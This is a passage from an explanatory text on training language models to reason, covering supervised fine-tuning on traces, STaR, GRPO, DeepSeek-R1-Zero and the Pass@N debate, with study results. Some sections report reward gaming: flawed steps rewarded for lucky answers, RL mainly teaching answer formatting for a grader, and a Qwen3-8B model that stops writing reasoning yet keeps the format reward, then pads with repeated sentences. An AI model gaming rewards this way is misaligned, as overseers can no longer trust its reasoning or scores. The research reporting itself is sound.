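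This is a good reply to anyone who takes a model's sensitivity to content as proof that it cannot reason, since most people would fail the same test. It has less bearing on deliberate reasoning, because the participants chose the likelier of two endings to a short story, and nobody asked them to state a rule and check each step. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87%, but both predicted human answers less well than the weaker gemma-4-12b did. If fine-tuning makes a model more rigorous, it may well also make it less like the average person.

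## Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning traces is the most direct way to teach a model to reason in steps. It takes little compute and often raises scores a lot, but the training objective doesn't measure whether a step is valid.

### What the loss measures

Each training example consists of a problem, x, and a trace of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on that ends in the answer. As in the original training, the model assigns a probability p to each token from everything before it. The loss for the example is

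L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the trace. Training adjusts the model to make this number smaller. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.2 adds 1.61.

Suppose the problem is 3x + 6 = 21 and the trace is "Subtract 6 from both sides: 3x = 15. Divide both sides by 3: x = 5." Suppose also that the trace is 30 tokens long and "15" is a single token. One model gives "15" a probability of only 0.2 and "27" nearly all the rest, because it tends to add the 6 instead of subtracting it. It gives every other token in the trace 0.99, so its loss is 29 × 0.01 + 1.61 = 1.90. A second model does the algebra perfectly but usually begins "Take 6 from each side". It gives "Subtract" a probability of 0.1 and every other token 0.99, so its loss is 29 × 0.01 + 2.30 = 2.59, which is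 higher than the loss of the model that would usually write 3x = 27.

The loss measures how closely the model matches one particular text, so it penalises an equally good solution in different words. If the example contained the mistake 3x = 14, training would make that mistake more likely. The model also gets no practice at recovering from its own errors, because the earlier tokens always come from the example. If it later writes 3x = 27 by mistake, it will probably divide by 3 and report that x is 9.

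Even so, SFT can teach valid steps. A model can't predict the numbers in an equation's solution from the equation's phrasing, so when it is trained on thousands of different equations, it can get a low loss on those numbers only by working them out. The small models that Nadgir and colleagues trained on full states evidently learned to do this.

### Where the traces come from

People can write traces, but they are slow and expensive, and their explanations are often poor. A stronger model can supply hundreds of thousands of traces quickly, and a program can discard those with wrong answers. This approach, called distillation, requires a teacher model that can already solve the problems, and the student picks up the teacher's habits along with its methods.

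A model can also learn from its own successes. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, described a procedure that needs only a few worked examples and a large set of problems with known answers:

1. Show the model about ten worked examples and have it write reasoning and an answer for every problem in the set.
2. Keep the traces that end in the right answer.
3. For each problem it got wrong, tell the model the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. Keep the traces that succeed, and delete the hint.
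4. Fine-tune the original model on all the traces kept.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the new model until it stops improving.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the model scored 36.6% when prompted with examples of reasoning, 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone and 72.5% after STaR. On grade-school mathematics, the scores were 3.1%, 5.8% and 10.7%. In a small survey, people were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to human-written ones, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of getting good explanations from people.

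The weakness of this method is that step 2 checks only the answer. Bad working seldom produces the right sum in an addition problem, but CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a fifth of pure guesses pass. For some of the trained model's correct answers, the reasoning consisted of a property the answer must have and an unexplained assertion that the chosen option had it. Fine-tuning on such pseudo-logic produces more of it. The researchers tried to collect more correct answers by sampling more varied attempts, but more of those answers came from bad reasoning and the resulting models were worse.

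Step 3 has the model reason backwards from a known answer, much as people look for reasons to support a hunch. It added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA but only 0.6 on the mathematics. STaR needs a model that can already solve some of the problems, and the older GPT-2 could not start improving even on addition. Because STaR keeps only the traces that reach the correct answer, it is closely related to reinforcement learning.

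### Including the search in the solution

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that the false starts missing from published solutions matter little for school algebra, where the written steps are more or less how anyone finds the answer, but a great deal for hard problems. They write the true process as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

where q is the question, the z's are thoughts that nobody publishes, the s's are the published steps and a is the answer.

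Their example comes from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line passes through one of a finite set of points, no three of which lie on a straight line. It rotates clockwise about that point until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot, and this continues forever. The problem is to show that the starting line and point can be chosen so that every point serves as a pivot infinitely often. The proof takes a few sentences and begins by choosing a line with about half the points on each side. The reason for this choice becomes clear only at the end, and only a handful of more than 600 contestants solved the problem. A model that learns to write that first step immediately after the question must either have done the search without writing anything down or have memorised the proof.

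Xiang and colleagues propose training on the search as well, which they call Meta Chain-of-Thought. A program explores possible steps, backtracking from dead ends, until it finds a solution that passes a check. Developers then write out the whole search as one text and use it for supervised fine-tuning.

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, had already tried this on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 34, a clean solution is 8 × 5 = 40, 2 × 3 = 6, 40 − 6 = 34. A search trace might start with 8 + 5 = 13, find that 13, 2 and 3 cannot make 34, and go back. The researchers trained one small model from scratch on 500,000 search traces, of which only 57% reached a solution, and another on the best solution to every problem. The model trained on search traces solved 51.27% of new problems, and the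 one trained on best solutions solved 25.73%. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the search models also solved 36% of a set of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the search programs used to generate the training data could solve.

The comparison somewhat favours search, because a model that backtracks can try many combinations in one trace while the other gets a single attempt. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation. The model without backtracking used it to produce several independent solutions, and succeeded if any was right. It did better on Countdown, while the backtracking model did better on Sudoku.

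In Countdown, the backtracking model tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the search program it had learned from. This is because the loss treats the wrong moves in a search trace like any other tokens, so the model learns to make them as well as to recover from them. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) describes a more explicit approach, in which the training data includes a special backtrack marker after a wrong step so that the model learns when to return. Developers could also leave the wrong step out of the loss.

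Fine-tuning larger models on traces with visible checking and backtracking has clearly worked better than fine-tuning them on tidy ones. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, another Alibaba model, and compared this with training on short solutions. The original model scored 84.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Training on short solutions lowered the score to 70.4%, while training on long traces raised it to 89.2%.

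One short solution they print shows what can go wrong. The problem asks how many integers n make the square root of (log n² − (log n)²)/(log n − 3) a real number, with logarithms to base 10. The solution derives n > 1000, then 1 ≤ n ≤ 100. Since both can't hold, it drops the first condition and answers 100. The correct answer is 901. Every sentence reads like mathematics, but the contradiction should have prompted a check of the earlier steps.

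### What a thousand examples can do

Fine-tuning on very few long traces turned out to be effective. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a trace for each. They selected 1,000 well-formatted questions from 50 subject areas that were too hard for two Qwen models. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these questions and their traces took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 26.7% to 50.0%.

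The AIME has only 30 problems, so this was a rise from 8 correct answers to 15. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 16 correct answers, and training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 11. Adding the word "Wait" when the model would have stopped raised the score to as much as 56.7%, or 17 problems. However, in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) argues that longer thinking appears to help such models mostly because cutting traces short lowers their scores.

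Muennighoff and colleagues' automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 training traces correct. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned to reason during its original training, and that fine-tuning merely activated this ability.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, reached a similar conclusion with 817 examples, chosen from tens of millions of problems for their difficulty and for solutions that explained and checked each step. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the same Qwen model's score on the AIME from 16.5% to 57.1%. An experiment with an older model supports the idea that the Qwen model already had the skills before fine-tuning. The older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, has the same architecture and number of parameters, but it was originally trained on poorer data, particularly in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning on the same examples, it scored 10.0%.

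Li, Cao and colleagues gave several models many attempts at each of a set of olympiad problems before any fine-tuning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With 2 to 16 attempts, the original models did about as well as the fine-tuned ones did with a single attempt. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and it gained little from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning apparently made good solutions more frequent in models that could already produce them occasionally.

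"Already present" is imprecise. Alibaba had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before any of these researchers did, so some of its skills may come from that stage rather than the base model. More examples also help. A model that DeepSeek distilled from 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on the same AIME. It is reasonable to conclude that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had the mathematical knowledge and could perform most of the individual steps, and that a thousand traces taught it to keep going, check its work and try again.

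### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

If traces mainly teach a way of working, errors in their details should do little harm. Li, Cao and colleagues tested this by damaging their 4,618 traces in different ways and fine-tuning a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The table gives average percentage accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
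| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| "Wait", "but" and similar phrases removed | 63.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Wrong answers and wrong digits in the traces lowered scores by a few points, while shuffling the steps removed the entire benefit. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the content of a trace's steps matters little compared with its structure.

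Accuracy collapses between 70% and 100% random digits, and simple arithmetic may explain why. If a random digit from 0 to 9 replaces 70% of the digits, the right digit still appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each wrong one with probability 0.07. A model that learns these proportions and writes the most likely digit will still calculate correctly. Once every digit is random, the right one is no more likely than any other. If this explanation is right, the model still learned correct arithmetic from the partly corrupted traces, despite a lot of noise.

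The student was also a capable model that could already do arithmetic, so the results don't show that a weaker one could learn from nonsense. Training small models from scratch on corrupted traces is a better test of that. A trace with a wrong final answer may still contain dozens of correct steps. In the shuffling experiments, the researchers altered only the exploratory part of each trace and left a correct, orderly solution at the end, so the models saw sound arguments in every version.

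"Structure" may be a misleading name for what shuffling destroys, because a step usually relies on earlier results and moving it separates it from its premises. The result is therefore consistent with Nadgir and colleagues' finding that models learn best when each line follows from the text just before it. The researchers scored only final answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the fine-tuned models' own steps were valid.

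### Traces that branch too often

Two sets of correct traces can teach a model very different habits. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected traces for about 500,000 mathematics problems from both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They kept only traces with correct answers and fine-tuned four models on each set. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five sets of competition problems.

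| Student | R1 traces | gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The student models learned more from gpt-oss's traces than from R1's, even though their training loss was much higher on gpt-oss's, at about 0.6 per token compared with 0.2 to 0.3. Training them for longer and allowing longer outputs did not close the accuracy gap.

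The difference in loss came mostly from routine text. R1's traces contained more tokens that are easy to predict, such as those in "3 + 2 = 5", which lowered its average loss. The losses were much closer on selected words that mark a turn in the argument, such as "perhaps" and "thus" (1.53 for R1 and 1.78 for gpt-oss).

The researchers had another model label each step to find out what the turns consisted of. In R1's traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% carried the current one forward. For gpt-oss, the figures were 22.5% and 74.6%. In R1's traces, 53% of the steps that proposed an idea were followed directly by a step proposing a different one, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. The students learned these patterns, and those trained on R1's traces sometimes returned to dead ends they had already explored. Randomly deleting a tenth of the steps before training made little difference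 to the R1 students but hurt the gpt-oss students more, as one would expect if many of R1's steps led nowhere.

Li, Xi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on only the half of R1's traces with the smallest share of steps containing words like "perhaps" and "alternatively". Accuracy rose from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training on the other half reduced it to 56.2%. Removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered accuracy to 54.5%, so length was not the problem. But the 2.2-point improvement is less than half the 5.3-point gap between the two teachers, so frequent branching can't be the whole explanation.

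These results are consistent with the success of search traces on Countdown. A dead end is instructive if the trace follows the idea far enough to show why it fails. Proposing five ideas in a row without pursuing any of them is closer to what nostalgebraist called babbling, because it gives the critic nothing to check.

### Style and ability

The main objection to learning by imitation predates reasoning models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several open models on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, however, broad imitation either failed to improve the models' scores or lowered them. On a set of factual questions, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before fine-tuning and 15%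 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did the same 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. The imitators sounded authoritative in 98% of their answers, but one imitator's neatly organised comparison of two machine-learning algorithms was entirely wrong.

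Results from distilling reasoning traces partly answer this objection. AIME answers are whole numbers that are either right or wrong, so a model could not go from 16.5% to 57.1% just by writing more confidently. The traces also contain more to learn from than ChatGPT's finished answers did, because they include the working. In other respects, the later results support Gudibande and colleagues, who found that imitation works much better on a narrow task and that a stronger starting model helps more than extra examples. Mathematics is a fairly narrow target, and the older Qwen model gained far less from LIMO's examples than its successor did.

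Models can still learn the style of reasoning without learning to reason. When Li, Cao and colleagues deleted 67% of the steps from their training traces, the resulting model wrote nine times as much as the original and used phrases such as "wait" 45 times as often, but its accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.5%. When they trained on shuffled steps, the model began more than 92% of its responses with a phrase like "Wait" or "Alternatively", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider.

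## Reinforcement learning on correct answers

Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a model's own attempts instead of training it to copy someone else's. The model therefore practises recovering from the mistakes it makes, and any wording of a correct solution can earn the reward. Developers need problems whose answers a program can check, but no teacher model. However, the program usually checks only the final answer, so the steps will become more rigorous only if rigour helps the model get answers right.

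### How the reward reaches the steps

The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes it as the dominant method for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming. It works like this:

1. Give the model a problem and have it write a group of responses, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
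2. Give each response a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Calculate each response's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.
4. Adjust the model to make every token more likely in responses with a positive advantage and less likely in the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage.
5. Repeat with new problems and new responses from the updated model.

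Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

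Every token in a response gets the same advantage. For the earlier equation, 3x + 6 = 21, a model might write "3x = 27, so x = 5". Both steps are wrong but the answer is right, so training makes both steps more likely. If another response does the algebra correctly and then miscopies the answer, training makes its correct steps less likely. STaR also reinforces errors in responses that happen to reach the right answer.

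Over many attempts, valid reasoning should still win if it leads to right answers more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this. Let p be the share of responses with a valid trace, α the chance that a valid trace ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an invalid one does. In a large group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

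- (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for valid traces
- −p(α − β)/σ for invalid traces

If α is greater than β, training favours valid traces on average. For example, let p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, which might suit a problem with a numerical answer. Valid traces then have an average advantage of +1.46 and invalid ones −0.36. About 31% of the rewarded responses contain invalid reasoning, but training still clearly favours valid traces overall. If there are only two possible answers, a guess succeeds half the time, so we can set β to 0.5. The average advantages then shrink to +0.65 and −0.16, and 69% of the rewarded responses contain invalid reasoning.

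The type of question therefore matters a lot. Wen and colleagues also concede that α may not always exceed β, because a model can pick up biases during its original training that happen to give right answers, and RL would then reinforce those biases.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of this method is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied GRPO to a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They instructed the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate pairs of tags, and rewarded it for correct answers and for using the format, regardless of the content of the reasoning.

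The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Responses grew steadily longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work and explored alternatives. At one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. In one trace from that period, the model squares both sides of an equation twice, reaches a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "Wait, wait" and returns to the original equation.

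Checking and backtracking became common simply because they helped the model reach right answers, even though nobody had fine-tuned it on search traces like those for Countdown.

However, the traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers began with SFT on thousands of more readable examples. That version scored only 59.0% on the AIME. A round of RL raised the score to 74.0%, and after further SFT and RL it reached 79.8%.

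Longer responses are not always a sign of more thought. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in GRPO that can make incorrect responses progressively longer. The original algorithm divides each response's update by its number of tokens, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one. Guo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 still overthinks simple questions.

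Some checking and backtracking also appears in base models before any RL. In 2025 Kanishk Gandhi, who had led the Countdown experiments, and other researchers studied four habits that expert humans and strong models share: verifying results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. They found some of these in base models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. When asked how many residents of a town own four particular items, the model gets a negative number, writes that this is impossible and starts again.

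### Does RL add ability or select it?

If a base model already checks its work sometimes, RL might only make it do so more often. Yue and colleagues investigated this with Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while Pass@N for a large N measures how many problems it can solve at all. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

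They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 difficult competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage it solved.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the chance of success on one attempt, but reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. The same happened with other models, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. With many attempts at the 30 AIME problems, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with RL solved 19, and the base model solved the same 19 and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. The programming results are especially useful because programs have to pass a set of tests, so guessing hardly ever works.

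Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the RL model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. The RL solutions had low perplexity, much like the base model's most typical responses, and they concluded that the base model could already write them. This is weaker evidence, because it covers only two problems and an average can hide a single unlikely but crucial step. In a 1,000-token solution, a token with a probability of one in a million adds only 0.014 to the average loss and raises perplexity by about 1.4%.

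GRPO helps explain these results because it can reinforce only what the model writes. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, all eight attempts in a group will fail 92% of the time, so the model usually learns nothing from that problem. On easier problems, reinforcing one successful approach makes others less likely, including some that would have solved different problems. To test whether this loss of variety explained the decline, Yue and colleagues made the RL model's output as random as the base model's, but this reversed only part of the decline.

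By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces beat its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because the traces contained methods the base model hardly ever used. Meyer and Frederick's distinction between careless and hopeless people is a good analogy. RL on answers helps a model that can solve a problem but usually doesn't, as a careless person might, while a model that can't solve it, like a hopeless person, needs examples of how to do so.

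Merely selecting solutions is still very useful, because a user who gets 256 answers to a hard question normally can't tell which is right. Rigour also depends on reliability. A proof with one bad step in twenty fails, so making good steps more likely is a large part of teaching rigour.

### Scoring the trace as well as the answer

Wen and colleagues object that Pass@N counts lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with a thousand attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with a variant of GRPO.

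The base model caught up on ordinary Pass@N as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the trace also had to be correct, the RL model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training, so it could not have memorised them. The RL model's advantage was small on two easier sets of problems, because the base model soon found valid solutions to those as well. The RL model had no advantage on a set with many physics questions.

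Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the traces themselves. On the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve, the base model produced at least one valid trace for 24 of 25, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These results suggest that base models can reason validly on hard problems, but the checks covered few problems and none of the larger models.

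Errors in traces are also easy to miss. The response about the town's residents is one of two that Yue and colleagues selected by hand as correct. In the problem, 195, 367, 562 and 900 residents own the four items, and these counts add up to 2,024. Exactly two items are owned by 437 residents, and exactly three by 234. If X residents own all four, then 2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X = 900, so X = 73. In its final attempt, the base model writes 1,924 instead of 2,024 for the total, and 805 instead of 905 for 437 + 2 × 234. Both figures are 100 too low, so the errors cancel and the model still answers 73, which means that a reward based only on the answer would reinforce both errors.

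Wen and colleagues had too many traces to read, so they used a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as a judge. They ran it several times on each trace and checked some of its hardest decisions by hand. The RL model still outperformed the base model when a trace counted as correct only if every run approved it. But the judge had been trained on a reasoning model's traces, so it may have been biased toward orderly solutions like those over the base model's untidy ones. The case for RL would be stronger if a proof checker had given the same verdicts.

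Their training records are more informative than the dispute over Pass@N. They repeated the DAPO training and tracked the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning traces. That share rose from the start, as their theorem predicts, but slowly. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. Once every attempt at a question gives the right answer, all the advantages are zero, so GRPO can't correct the remaining flaws, and developers would have to reward the reasoning steps themselves to do so.

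### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped training too soon. Wen and colleagues cite two projects that trained models for longer or on more varied tasks. ProRL reports new patterns of reasoning, but also some loss in Pass@N. AceReason-Nemotron reports improvements in Pass@N for up to 1,024 attempts.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, resumed training a small Qwen model after its progress seemed to have stopped. Another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy, measured without regard to answer format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. The model became more reliable, but this doesn't show that it could solve anything new. In a separate test on 29 grade-school problems that a model solved only after RL, its base model solved all of them when given 64 attempts at each.

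Extra RL can't help with problems on which every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find those at the edge of its ability. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, applied GRPO, and repeated the cycle twice. Across five models, ordinary RL lowered Pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, while the version with a teacher raised it by 9.8 points, apparently because imitating the teacher gave RL new solutions to reinforce.

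RL on answers alone mostly makes a model better at using abilities it already has, at least in the training runs that academics can afford. Most public experiments use models with at most 32 billion parameters. A company with a stronger base model, more varied problems and far more computing power could get a different result, because a model that makes millions of attempts has more rare successes to learn from.

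### When to reason and how to reason

Pass@N measures a model's outputs. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) investigated what fine-tuning changes inside the model. If a fine-tuned model has only learned when to use skills that its base model already had, then the base model should reason nearly as well when a separate system triggers those skills at the right times. They built such a system for nine pairs of base and fine-tuned models.

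The researchers first sorted each fine-tuned model's reasoning into categories. Each model answered about 12,000 questions, and the researchers recorded its internal activity during each sentence of its reasoning. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes complex data as combinations of a few recurring patterns, to sort the sentences into between 5 and 15 types for each model. Another language model named the types, with labels such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations".

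Next, they looked for a way to make the base model produce each type of sentence. They ran the base model over the fine-tuned model's traces and noted where it would have written a different token. For each type, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the base model's internal activity to make the fine-tuned model's token more likely. A small network set the strength of each vector.

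Finally, the researchers had the two models write solutions together. When both models predicted the same next token, the hybrid wrote it. When they disagreed, a program used the fine-tuned model's internal activity to determine the category and added the matching vector to the base model, which then chose the token. The base model thus supplied the words, while the fine-tuned model determined when to reason in a particular way.

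Venhoff and colleagues measured how far the hybrid closed the accuracy gap between the two models. For example, on grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, its RL-trained version 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid closed about 94% of the gap. The table gives their results on MATH500, in per cent. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models are Qwen2.5 base models trained with RL, and the R1-Distill models were trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

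| Fine-tuned model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Fine-tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | RL | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | RL | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 82.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | RL | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 49.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | SFT | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 5.7 |
| R1-Distill-8B | SFT | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1.2 |
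| R1-Distill-14B | SFT | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18.3 |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3 |

Over three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the RL models. These hybrids needed steering on only 5% to 12% of tokens. For the SFT models, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, which matches the average for two of the three sets. The average for all three is about 8.5%.

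For two of the RL models, steering closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing categories at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrids worse than the base models.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while SFT on another model's traces teaches it new methods. This agrees with the Pass@N results. The comparison at 32 billion parameters is particularly good evidence because both kinds of fine-tuned model started from the same base model. Knowing when to reason is a large part of deliberate reasoning, and people who carelessly answer "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball problem lack it.

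However, the inference from these results to "when, not how" has several weak points. All four RL models come from one project and one family of base models. The fine-tuned model also does more than set the timing, because it runs at every token and the hybrid can depart from its choices only where the two models disagree. The vectors were trained on the fine-tuned model's next tokens, so they may contain some of the "how". For the larger RL models, about half the gap on the harder problems remains unexplained and could reflect new skills. The researchers also acknowledge that the poor results for SFT could mean their method failed to find suitable vectors.

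Venhoff and colleagues also prompted the models differently. They asked the fine-tuned models to reason step by step, but gave the base models and hybrids only the bare question. Part of the gap may therefore arise because the bare question doesn't lead the base model to write out a solution, which a better prompt could fix. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) showed that such effects can be large. They used RL to train a single steering vector in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it closed more than half the gap between the base model and full RL training. The vector mostly made the model begin its response with "To", as in "To solve this". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any training, raised average accuracy by 10 to 11 points.

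Du and colleagues found that the early stages of RL made even more superficial changes to a small Qwen model. After brief training, the features that had grown most corresponded to line breaks, mathematical symbols and the beginnings of steps. Adding these features to the original model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2% when answers had to be in the required tags, slightly above the RL model's 17.5%. Its accuracy changed much less when format didn't matter, which suggests that RL had mostly taught the model to put answers where the grader would find them. Venhoff and colleagues used a grader that agreed closely with human markers, so missing tags are unlikely to explain their results, but any study that reports a large gain from brief RL should rule out this explanation.

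### When the reasoning disappears

DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote more and more as training went on, but Qwen3-8B stopped reasoning altogether when trained with a similar reward. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas had done better on a benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model could gain or lose up to 1 more point depending on whether it included the reasoning tags and the answer label.

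Partway through training with a variant of GRPO, the model stopped writing reasoning but still earned the points for format. The researchers then penalised responses shorter than 600 characters, and the model began repeating three or four sentences before giving its prediction. After training, it correctly predicted which of two ideas would win 72.73% of the time, compared with 25.31% before. Guessing would score 25%, because a prediction counted only if the model picked the correct idea in both orders.

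The task makes this outcome less surprising. There are only two possible answers, so bad reasoning often earns the reward. Written steps also seem to add little, since a copy of the model trained by SFT to give only the answer scored 77.10%, higher than any version that wrote reasoning. In competition mathematics, however, a transformer often can't reach the answer without writing down intermediate results. RL on answers encourages written reasoning on tasks where the model needs it to be right, but on other tasks it can just as easily train the model to stop writing its reasoning.

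Mule and colleagues restored coherent reasoning by first fine-tuning the model on explanations from published papers, much as DeepSeek's researchers did with readable examples. After the same kind of RL, this version scored 71.35%. A version trained with another variant of GRPO got the same score, but its traces shrank to superficial remarks, such as that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

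## Rewarding valid steps and complete proofs

Reinforcement learning on final answers leaves some bad reasoning in place, because a flawed argument that reaches the right answer earns the full reward. Developers can reward valid steps or complete proofs instead, but they then need a judge that can tell a valid argument from one that only looks valid. Building that judge is much of the work.

### Right answers without proofs

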